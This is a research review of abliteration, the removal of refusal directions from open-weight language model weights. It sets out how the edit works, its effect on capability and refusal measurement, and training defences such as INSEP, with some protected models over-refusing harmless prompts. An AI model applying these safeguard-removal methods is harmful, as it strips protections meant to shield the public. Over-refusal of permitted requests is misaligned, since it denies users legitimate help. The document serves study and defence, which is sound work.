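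Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried distillation, a gentler method, using the same 500 prompts but training the model to match the original model's output scores. This left attack success on Mistral at 46.7%, close to where it had started, and raised refusals of harmless prompts only to 18.1%. Because distillation preserves the reference model's behavior, using an abliterated model as the reference would probably preserve the lack of refusals. Restoring refusals through distillation would therefore require the unedited model as the reference.

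Access to the original weights also makes a repair possible without any safety examples. The edit subtracted r (rᵀW) from each matrix, and anyone can recover that term by subtracting the edited weights from the original ones. Suppose a later fine-tune added ΔW to the edited model. Adding the missing term back gives

W′ + ΔW + r (rᵀW) = W + ΔW

which is the original matrix with the fine-tune's changes on top. This reverses the edit exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse as before. The fine-tune adapted to a model without the direction, and its changes could weaken refusal themselves, as happened with the unedited models.

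Lee and colleagues tested a related repair on models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning. They split the change to each matrix into a sum of simple parts and removed the two largest, which restored refusal rates of 76% to 100% on four models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, after longer harmful training, the repair recovered only about a third of the original refusal rate, and it failed completely when they designed the training to defeat it. Undoing an unknown fine-tune is therefore less reliable than undoing a known edit.

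Restored refusal still depends on the model's weights, so someone could compute a new refusal direction and edit the weights again, though it is uncertain how well that would work. After training on the 500 safety examples, Llama refused all 60 harmful prompts. Removing its current refusal direction stopped only 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. For Mistral, the figure fell from 42% to 19%.

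Other edits might still remove the new refusals, despite these low figures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado looked for the direction at only one layer, and they acknowledge that another layer or direction could account for the refusals that remained. Labunets used just 40 prompts to train OLMo-2-1B to refuse harmless chemistry questions, and removing one newly computed direction reduced those refusals.

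## What else changes in an edited model?

Abliteration usually leaves most of a model's general ability intact, but it changes more than refusal. Some edited models lose much of their skill at mathematics or coding. In one experiment, edited models made different decisions on a task that the originals had never refused. A model that stops refusing a task doesn't necessarily do it well.

### General ability

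In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared edited models with the originals on general benchmarks and reported little loss. The belief that the edit affects little besides refusal dates from that work. Later comparisons mostly support it, with some large exceptions.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, edited each of three models in three ways. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the nine edited versions lost more than 1.6 percentage points on tests of academic knowledge or everyday reasoning. On grade-school math problems, seven moved by about 1.5 points or less, a change small enough that it could be chance. One lost 4.5 points, and another fell from 70.9% to 52.1%.

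Math may suffer most because a small error in an early step carries through to the answer. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same mechanisms in the model. But the model that lost 18.8 points kept almost the same math score under two other edits, so any overlap can't be the whole explanation. Young doesn't report how many refusals those two edits removed, so they may have been gentler.

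*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a larger study by the same author, covers 42 edited versions of ten models. Average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, math, instruction following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A variant of the edit that removed more refusals lowered scores much more in two of the four models Young tried it on. One lost 8.1 points on average, and the other lost 21.4, with a 53-point drop on one coding benchmark.

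Removing nearly all refusals doesn't have to lower a model's scores this much. Young also tested models that other people had published, including two that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of harmful prompts. Their average scores were within a point of the originals'.

All but one of Young's 42 edited models also refused fewer harmless prompts. The exception was a failed edit that hadn't reduced refusals of harmful prompts either. Some users abliterate a model because it refuses too many harmless prompts, and for them this change is intended.

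### Why a small change in the first token isn't enough

People who edit models often check for damage by looking at the first token of the answer to a harmless prompt. If P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i, and Q(i) is the edited model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

One measure of how much an edit changes a model compares the edited model's probabilities with the original's. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they diverge. It takes little computation, but it's a poor guide to what the edited model can still do.

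In Young's 2025 comparison, the edited model with the lowest divergence, 0.043, lost 4.5 points on math. Another model with a divergence of 0.317 lost only 0.15 points, while one with a divergence of 0.248 lost 18.8 points.

The larger study also found almost no relationship between first-token divergence and the change in benchmark scores. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that more divergence always went with a worse change. Young had selected the models to have a divergence of at most 0.1, so this doesn't show that larger values are harmless. But a value under 0.1 doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores will hold steady, since the model that lost 21.4 points had passed this check.

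A program can begin normally and go wrong twenty lines later, which a test of the first token can't detect. Young therefore also measured divergence over whole answers. This involves taking an answer y₁ to y_T that the original model wrote and calculating how much less likely the edited model finds each token:

d = (1/T) Σ [log p_original(y_t) − log p_edited(y_t)]

In this measure, each probability depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. The correlation between the measure and the change in benchmark scores was −0.48. It's a better warning sign, but it can't replace testing the model on real tasks.

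### Decisions and confidence

Benchmarks with right answers can also miss changes in a model's inclinations. The weight edit can cause such changes because it removes the component along the refusal direction on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. This does no harm if later layers use that component only for refusal. But the direction can also reflect topic, wording and perhaps a general tone of caution, so removing it could affect answers unrelated to refusal.

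Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such effects in a task with nothing to refuse. The paper is a July 2026 draft by a single independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund. Fafuła had a model play the fund's research director and predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall. The model also gave its confidence from 0 to 1, a time horizon, its reasons and a one-sentence argument against its own decision.

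Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is close to a coin flip, so a model can't predict it well through skill. A consistent difference between the predictions of an original model and its edited version would therefore reflect a difference in inclination.

The experiment used Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, along with an abliterated version of each from the same publisher. All four models received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcripts on 60 companies listed in Warsaw, covering 18 weeks. Each model made 5,400 decisions, five for each company in each week. The two unedited models made all 10,800 of their decisions without a refusal.

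The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of that sentence | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

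The shift towards optimism is the strongest result. Fafuła had registered three predictions before collecting the data, and this was the only one the experiment confirmed. The 95% confidence intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because decisions about the same week aren't independent. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, since both versions of each model saw the same information. The edited models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

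Qwen expressed more confidence after the edit, while Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. The difference in direction is statistically clear, but Gemma's change is so small that it is safer to say its average barely moved. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less did rise from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Fafuła argues that if the edit simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident.

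Gemma's lower stated confidence didn't make its decisions less consistent. In every model, between 91% and 95% of repeated decisions agreed. The edits did little noticeable damage to instruction following. All four models formatted their answers correctly every time, and the only notable decline was in how often Gemma named a specific price or level that would change its decision, which fell from 95% of cases to 85%. No model beat buying and holding shares.

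The experiment has no control model with an equally large edit along a random direction, so we can't tell whether the refusal direction itself affects optimism or whether any edit of that size would shift a model's decisions. Two models shifting the same way is weak evidence for the first explanation, because random shifts would match half the time. The publisher also hasn't fully disclosed the editing procedure, and Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish.

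Differences in how models are packaged can look like effects of an edit. Fafuła discarded a run after finding that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the instructions, then repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed with different software, and its main finding didn't hold up in the cleaner experiment. Other studies of published models may contain similar unnoticed errors.

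### Compliance is not competence

An answer that counts as compliance may still be wrong or useless. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models (up to 3 billion parameters), using 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for clear misuse. They removed the refusal direction while the models ran instead of editing the weights.

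The table gives averages over the three models. The security score runs from 0 to 1, and unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests that got an answer with procedural language.

| Condition | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.46 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.47 |
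| Trained on security examples | 0.87 | 0% | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction greatly increased unsafe compliance but barely improved the security score. The unedited models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so eliminating refusals could not have raised the score much. If the refused tasks had scored zero and the models could do them as well as the rest, answering all of them would have raised the score from 0.46 to only about 0.55 (0.46 / 0.83).

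Even the small gain is doubtful. Removing a random direction reduced refusals of security tasks by the same amount, and in a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the security score on all three models. The rise in unsafe compliance, from about 3 to 14 of 30 responses, is harder to dismiss because removing a random direction had no such effect. However, David and Gervais scored these responses with fixed rules, so the figures don't show that the answers would have worked.

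Training on security examples improved the score far more, which suggests that the models had mainly lacked skill. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the training examples were synthetic and the scoring followed a rubric. In a small test that ran the repaired code, the unedited model and the one without its refusal direction each solved one of four tasks, and the trained model solved two.

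Tasks with many steps can expose other weaknesses. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes a second study by David and Gervais, in which models investigated vulnerabilities by reading files and running commands in an isolated environment. They compared four models with less restricted versions published by other people, running each model five times on each of 30 tasks.

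An abliterated Llama-3.1-8B solved none of its 150 runs, while the original solved five. Problems using the tools accounted for 124 of the abliterated model's failures and 35 of the original's. An abliterated Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved three runs and the original solved eight, a difference small enough to be chance.

Uncensored versions of two Gemma 4 models did better than their originals. The uncensored 31-billion-parameter model succeeded in 21 runs, compared with one for the original. Neither refused in any run, so fewer refusals can't explain the improvement. The uncensored Gemmas were also better at ordinary coding. David and Gervais caution that the people who made these versions may have changed more than refusal, for example through fine-tuning or compression.

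Edited models are more willing to try the hardest tasks, which were to prove that a vulnerability could be triggered and to verify that a patch had fixed it. But none of the models, edited or not, could do these tasks reliably.

### When keyword counts and judges disagree

Refusal becomes harder to measure after an edit. Counting stock refusal phrases assumes that a model either declines or answers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues gave an example of a response that opened with a refusal and then supplied harmful content. Other example responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content.

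*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares keyword counts with the judge model WildGuard on responses to 972 harmful prompts. When Young searched the first 100 tokens of each response for refusal phrases, the average refusal rate over the 42 edited models was within half a point of the judge's. The two rates differed by an average of 7 points for each model, but the keyword rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the differences largely cancelled out in the overall average. Someone choosing between two edits by keyword count could therefore pick the one that is less effective by the judge's measure.

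Matching rates can also hide disagreement about individual responses. Over full responses, the keyword search and the judge gave the same label 92% of the time on unedited models and 72% on the edited models in the main part of the study. Some of that agreement is luck, since two methods that label most responses as refusals will often coincide. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

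Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the edited models, the keyword search labelled 42.0% of responses as refusals and the judge labelled 32.3%, so they would agree by chance about 53% of the time. Their observed agreement was 0.72, so κ was (0.72 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.40, compared with 0.73 on the unedited models.

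Disclaimers explain much of the disagreement between keyword searches and the judge. An edited model may answer a request and then add that the activity is illegal, which a keyword search counts as a refusal. Over full responses, keyword searches gave refusal counts 8.4 points higher than the judge's on average. Young's earlier comparison of 900 responses found a larger gap, with 72.2% classed as non-refusals by keywords and 95.7% by a trained classifier.

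Nobody checked the larger study's labels by hand, so we can't be sure WildGuard judged correctly. A second judge model agreed with it much more closely (κ = 0.82), but two judges can make the same mistakes. Young cites earlier research in which agreement with human labels was 0.37 for keywords and 0.61 for WildGuard, so WildGuard is probably more accurate than keywords, though far from perfect.

Even an accurate refusal rate would not measure how many answers were harmful. In the main part of the study, another classifier judged about 75% of the edited models' responses harmful when WildGuard hadn't labeled them as refusals. Responses also had a length limit, which about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached, so the judges often saw only the beginning of an answer.

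## Are newer models harder to edit, and can training protect refusal?

Newer open-weight models aren't consistently harder to abliterate than their predecessors. In the main comparison of older and newer releases, only one family became clearly more resistant, and only to one class of edit. Training can make refusal much harder to remove, but the protections work best against attacks like those their designers anticipated, and some make the model less useful.

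### Older and newer releases

The developer of a recent editing method claims that removing a refusal direction works on older models but falls far short on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by editing five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. In four pairs, the models have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the newer one came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. The fifth pair is Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, so its newer model is also smaller.

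The study covers two classes of edit. Direction-based edits estimate one or more refusal directions and remove them from the weights. The optimisation-based edit skips that estimate and adjusts the weights until harmful prompts produce internal outputs like those for harmless prompts, while barely changing those for harmless prompts.

Young gave every edit the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's first-token probabilities. Young then used the judge model WildGuard to measure residual refusal on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three edits, or four for the small Qwen pair.

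| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Whether newer models are harder to edit varies by model family. The newer OLMo model resisted direction-based edits more than the older one, but the newer Mistral Small did not. Results for the optimisation-based edit were also mixed, with much more refusal left in the newer large Qwen than in its predecessor, but much less in the newer Gemma.

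The comparison also depends on how often each model refused before editing. The newer Mistral Small's refusal rate was 17.9 percentage points higher than its predecessor's before editing and slightly lower after direction-based edits, so those edits removed more refusal from the newer model. For the large Qwen pair, the 10.7-point gap after editing is no wider than the gap before. Only the OLMo models had similar refusal rates before editing and very different rates afterward. Unedited, they refused 83.2% and 84.1% of the prompts, but after direction-based edits the older one refused 21.5% on average and the newer one 58.3%.

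### Why most of the differences could be chance

Each edit comes from a search that begins with random choices, so a second search on the same model may find a better or worse edit. Young ran the search twice for every edit of the small Qwen pair. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points between runs and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after the optimisation-based edit disappeared in the second run.

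Young ran only one search per method on the larger models, so had to assume that their results vary about as much as those of the small pair. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation σ of about 9.2 points for a single edit. The difference between two separately edited models then has a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 13 points. Averaging over three direction-based edits lowers it to σ√(2/3), or about 7.5 points.

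With this allowance, the 95% confidence interval for the OLMo increase is 22.1 to 51.7 points. The direction-based increases for the large Qwen and Gemma pairs are well within the range chance could produce. The optimisation-based results for those two pairs fall outside that range, but Gemma's only barely, with an interval of −51.6 to −0.5.

However, the variation may depend on the refusal rate itself, since a rate near 0% or 100% has less room to move than one near 50%. Young therefore also tried a standard deviation that changes with the rate p:

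σ(p) = 0.83 p(1 − p)

The newer large Qwen refused 40.4% of prompts after the optimisation-based edit, so its standard deviation would be 0.83 × 0.404 × 0.596, or about 20 points. Its 34.4-point increase could therefore be chance, and so could Gemma's decrease. Only OLMo's increase remains clear under both assumptions, which fit the repeated runs about equally well. That increase could also be chance if the variation were at the top of its estimated range.

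### What might explain the OLMo result

WildGuard and both OLMo models come from the same developer, and the OLMo models' training data include prompts from WildGuard's training set. WildGuard might therefore judge OLMo's answers differently from those of other models. But the increase was similar, at 32.3 points, with a second judge from another developer, so any such difference is unlikely to explain most of the result.

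The architecture could also interfere with the edit. The derivation given earlier assumes that an edited matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream. In the OLMo and Gemma models, each layer first rescales this output, multiplying different coordinates by different amounts. Rescaling can give the output a component along the refusal direction even if it had none before. When Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for the rescaling, the gap between the two OLMo models under that edit shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. The other two edits had no such correction, so rescaling may still account for some of the average increase.

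Differences in post-training are another possible explanation, but the study didn't measure how the models represent refusal. Young also cites a study of 24 open models in which the effect of a direction-based edit depended on the particular model rather than its size, and the best predictors were architecture and the method of safety training.

The newer OLMo is still easy to edit by other means. The optimisation-based edit left it refusing 10.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.7% for one of the published models mentioned earlier. The study's best edit of the newer large Qwen left it refusing 14.0%, compared with 1.4% for the other published model. The study's figures therefore measure how much refusal survives a fixed amount of searching, and a more persistent editor could remove more.

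### How the choice of prompts changes the answer

Of the 972 test prompts, 772 come from four public benchmarks. The other 200 ask for malicious code and come from a collection that Young compiled. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more of the malicious-code prompts than the older one, but 6.8 points less of the public prompts. The overall difference is the weighted average:

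(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

The resulting increase of 4.7 points is not representative of either set of prompts. On the public benchmarks alone, the newer Gemma would look slightly easier to edit. The pattern was reversed for OLMo, where the increase was 45.2 points on the public prompts but only 4.8 on malicious code.

Part of the Gemma difference existed before any edit, when the newer model refused 27.0 points more of the malicious-code prompts than its predecessor and 5.7 points fewer of the public ones. One of the three direction-based edits also failed on the newer Gemma, leaving it with a refusal rate of 90.1%, slightly above the 89.3% it had before the edit. That failure probably inflates the malicious-code difference measured after editing. Without the failed edit, the overall difference for Gemma would be −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

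Refusals of malicious-code requests don't resist every edit, since the optimisation-based one left very few in either Gemma model. But the result adds to the evidence that an overall refusal rate can hide large differences between kinds of request. A developer could therefore make a new model look safer or less safe by choosing different test prompts.

### Longer refusals with reasons

If the safety training method affects how well an edit works, developers may be able to protect refusal before releasing a model. The methods below try to preserve refusal itself rather than remove hazardous knowledge from the model.

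One idea is to change how the model refuses. Most refusals are short and begin similarly, which may concentrate the signal that produces them in one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request and explain why. The training set paired 4,289 harmful prompts with such refusals and 5,711 harmless prompts with ordinary answers.

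They then abliterated each model with and without this training. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by only 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abliteration then did more damage than usual. The edited Llama with longer refusals lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and about 11% of its responses were no longer coherent. An attacker would therefore end up with a less capable model that still refused most requests.

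These results are less conclusive than they look. The judge labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave only the neutral overview could count as refusing. The main comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the longer answers and how much from additional safety training. Training another set of models on the same prompts with ordinary short refusals would show this. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one kind of edit.

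### Training with the direction removed

Researchers can also train a model to refuse without its refusal direction. They apply directional ablation while training the model on harmful prompts, adjusting its weights to make refusal more likely. The model has to rely on something else to refuse, so removing the direction later should have less effect.

Early results from training models to protect refusal were encouraging. Young cites a study in which a method called ReFAT reduced the success rate of direction removal on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In another study, randomly removing the direction during training cut attack success by about 95%.

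A later comparison was much less favourable to ReFAT. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied it to eight models, attacked them in five ways, and scored the harmfulness of their responses from 0 to 1. ReFAT models averaged 0.586, worse than the 0.499 of models without added protection. The comparison used different models and attacks from the original study and ran ReFAT at its default settings, so the original result may still hold in its own setting, but it evidently doesn't generalize well.

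ART, a newer method that also trains with the direction removed, did better, with an average harm score of 0.352. However, one small Llama model trained with ART addressed the question directly in only 67% of its responses. It sometimes replied to harmless questions by claiming not to understand them.

This training may move a model's refusal signal instead of spreading it out. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model shifted refusal to a different depth in the network but left it concentrated in a few dimensions. Someone who computed a new direction from the protected model might then find one that removes refusal.

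### Several independent refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, February 2026) proposes repeating the training process until the model has several directions that can each produce a refusal on their own.

Each round begins by finding a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The method then removes that direction, along with all those from earlier rounds, while the model trains to refuse again. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, an activation h becomes

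h′ = h − QQᵀh

With a single direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. With several, it removes every combination of them, so the model can't restore refusal by mixing them and has to learn a new direction. The training data include 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. On the harmless prompts, the method leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to stay close to the original.

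Coalson and Hong tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak prompt. The average attack success rate was 1.6%, which was 90.3% to 97.3% lower than without the training. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, the highest rate among the methods that resisted the attacks well. Training about 5% of the parameters worked as well as training all of them, so the method may be practical for larger models.

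However, those headline results are for jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. Jailbreaks do weaken the refusal signal, and in the models Coalson and Hong examined, the six attacks reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction by up to 83%. But someone with the weights can look for several directions and remove them together. The low success of jailbreak prompts is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that the training would also protect against abliteration.

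### More varied refusal wording

Varying the first words of a refusal may have a similar effect without the repeated searches. Refusals that all begin with the same word move the activations in similar directions during training. If the openings varied more, removing one direction might leave more of the refusal signal in place.

Labunets measures this variety with the stable rank. Suppose we describe a set of vectors by its strength s₁, s₂ and so on along perpendicular axes, with s₁ the largest. The stable rank is

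(s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

The stable rank is 1 if one axis accounts for everything and 4 if four axes are equally strong. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If half the refusals begin with "I", it is 2, no matter how varied the other half is.

In the August 2026 experiment with 40 harmless chemistry questions, Labunets trained separate versions of OLMo-2-1B on refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Labunets stopped training each version once it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the versions started from similar refusal rates. The versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their activations and lost fewer refusals when one direction was removed.

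The experiment used one small model and an artificial refusal task. It didn't measure the effect on the model's general usefulness or test attacks that remove several directions. In a separate test without further training, removing a direction also had somewhat less effect on harmful prompts whose refusals began in more varied ways. Those were different prompts, though, so their subjects could explain part of the result. Labunets concludes that varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

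Young mentions varied refusal wording as one possible reason the newer OLMo resists abliteration. Nobody has yet checked whether the model's refusals or activations are more varied than its predecessor's.

### Hiding the difference between harmful and harmless prompts

The remaining approach targets the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. The difference-in-means method needs harmful and harmless prompts to produce different average activations. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase published in November 2026, trains the model to make the two groups' activations overlap along that direction.

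Let m_H and m_B be the average components of harmful and harmless activations along the difference-in-means direction, and let v_H and v_B be their variances. INSEP reduces

d = (m_H − m_B)² / (v_H + v_B)

The model can lower d by bringing the two groups' averages together or by spreading each group out. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't lower d, because it would reduce the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. At every step, the method selects and trains on the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to separate.

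Reducing d alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse. The training therefore also rewards the original model's refusals of harmful prompts and its helpful answers to harmless ones. In some training examples, the answer already begins with an agreeing phrase, so that the model learns to refuse even then.

Before training, the component along Llama-3.2-1B's difference-in-means direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. After training, its AUC was 0.488, no better than chance. A different direction still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.999, so the model still had the information needed to distinguish them. Removing that direction also did little to help an attacker, producing a harm score of 0.036, compared with 0.395 on the unprotected model. A direction can therefore distinguish harmful prompts without controlling whether the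 model refuses them.

Brugere and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the term that reduces d, and the harm score after ordinary direction removal rose from 0.052 to 0.381. The protection thus depends substantially on making the groups overlap, though the other parts of the training also help.

Other methods instead cause the attacker to estimate the refusal signal incorrectly. AMRA disguises the signal by mapping it to random substitutes. Young cites a method that adds a strong decoy direction, so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal signal in place. On Llama-3-8B, the decoy cut the success rate of one automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%. A related method lets the attacker remove refusal but trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests.

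### How the protections compare

Brugere and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing INSEP and six earlier protections against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth starts the model's answer with an agreeing phrase. For most of the weight edits, they trained each protection three times and attacked each result three times, so their averages reflect variation in both training and attack.

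A harm score alone would favour models that no longer work. Latent adversarial training (LAT), for example, disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It reduced harm on one Llama model to 0.003, but that model also refused more than 86% of harmless prompts. The researchers therefore combined harm with measures of usefulness:

score = (1 − harm) × U × K

U is the lowest of three numbers: the share of responses that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. K is the share of its original MMLU score that the model keeps, capped at 1. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.075, U was 0.936 and K was 1, which gives (1 − 0.075) × 0.936, or about 0.87.

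The table shows averages over the models. The last column uses the most successful attack on each model instead of the average over attacks.

| Protection | What the training does | Average harm | Score | Score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Makes harmful and harmless activations overlap | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | Pushes activations for harmful content elsewhere | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
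| ART | Trains with the direction removed | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | Trains with disturbed activations | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | Limits damage from harmful fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | – | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | Trains with the direction removed | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | Disguises the refusal signal | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the best average score by a wide margin, and its lead was larger under the worst attack. Every other protection scored lower than no protection on at least one of the eight models. AMRA had the second-lowest harm, but mostly because it damaged the models. With AMRA, only 17% of Gemma-2-2B's responses addressed the question.

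INSEP also has drawbacks. Phi-4 with INSEP refused about 22% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with about 10% for the least permissive unprotected model. INSEP was also less effective on Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.629. But Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score didn't change with INSEP, and the model refused only about one percentage point more of the harmless prompts.

INSEP's developers also chose the attacks and the scoring formula, so an independent test might produce a smaller lead. INSEP trains directly against the attack that begins with an agreeing phrase, but leaving that attack out made little difference. INSEP then scored 0.789, compared with 0.540 for the next best method. Brugere and colleagues also tried 100 configurations each of INSEP and four of the other methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The best configuration of those four methods scored 0.763, below INSEP's ordinary result.

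The comparison omits longer refusals, varied wording and the method of Coalson and Hong, so it doesn't show how they rank. The attackers' prompts also came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. In a check on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts from a different collection, the protected model had a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the unprotected model. This suggests the protection isn't limited to prompts from the training collections, at least on that model.

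### Attacks that the training didn't cover

A defence against one way of changing a model's weights often does little against another. Young cites a study in which abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with defences against harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% without any defence.

Conversely, protection against abliteration does not appear to extend to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues took seven protected versions of Llama-3.2-1B and briefly fine-tuned each on harmful examples. The version protected with INSEP then had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the unprotected model's 0.727. All seven versions scored within 0.07 of the unprotected model, and four did worse than it. Against the most successful abliteration attack on the same model, INSEP reduced the harm score from 0.832 to 0.146.

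Even among weight edits, results vary with the editing method. LAT's average harm score was 0.043 against one direction-based edit and 0.506 against an automated search for the best edit. INSEP's score against that search was only 0.081, and its worst results came most often from an edit that removes several directions.

INSEP also became less effective when attackers could estimate the direction from more places in the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score rose to 0.328, still below the unprotected model's 0.795. Longer training that covered those places lowered the score to 0.133. That result is promising, but the researchers knew which additional attack to train against.

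The INSEP experiments didn't include an attacker who optimises a new direction on the protected model. They also didn't include the optimisation-based edit from Young's comparison, which doesn't rely on the difference-in-means estimate that INSEP disrupts. Young recommends testing defences against such edits, since hiding the refusal direction may offer little protection when the attacker doesn't need to find one.

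## What does abliteration show about safeguards in released models?

Abliteration shows that a developer can't rely on trained refusal once a model's weights are public. Refusal controls whether the model answers but doesn't remove its knowledge, and someone with the weights can usually remove most refusals while keeping most of that knowledge. The resulting harm depends on how capable the model is and what people could already do without it.

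### Willingness and knowledge

A model can contain dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, while how readily it complies determines how much of that capability a user can reach. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which studies and counters terrorists' use of technology.

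A rough formula makes the distinction clearer. Suppose a model refuses a share r of harmful requests, and a share k of the answers it does give are correct and useful. The share of requests that produce useful help is then

h = (1 − r) × k

Abliteration lowers a model's refusal rate, r, but doesn't teach the model anything. The rate of successful harmful answers, h, is (1 − r)k, where k is the model's success rate when it doesn't refuse. If an edit cuts r from 0.95 to 0.10, h rises 18-fold, from 0.05k to 0.90k. After the edit, h is still below 2% for a weak model with a k of 0.02, but it is 54% for a strong model with a k of 0.6. In practice, k may be different for requests the model used to refuse, and some edits lower k by damaging the model.

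The experiments described earlier support this. Most of Young's edited models kept nearly all of their benchmark scores, and David and Gervais found that removing the refusal direction barely improved small models' performance on security tasks.

There is also strong evidence that people who have the weights can lower r, at least for models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The evidence is thinner for much larger models. Hadley cites ablation experiments on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, but warns that the procedure is uncertain at this scale and often makes the model worse.

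In September 2026, Anthropic reported using abliteration and other techniques on GLM-5.3, a popular open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. According to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026), the modified model failed every test of whether it would refuse ethically dubious requests. Because Anthropic combined several techniques, the result doesn't show how much abliteration would have achieved alone. Anthropic also isn't neutral, since it sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

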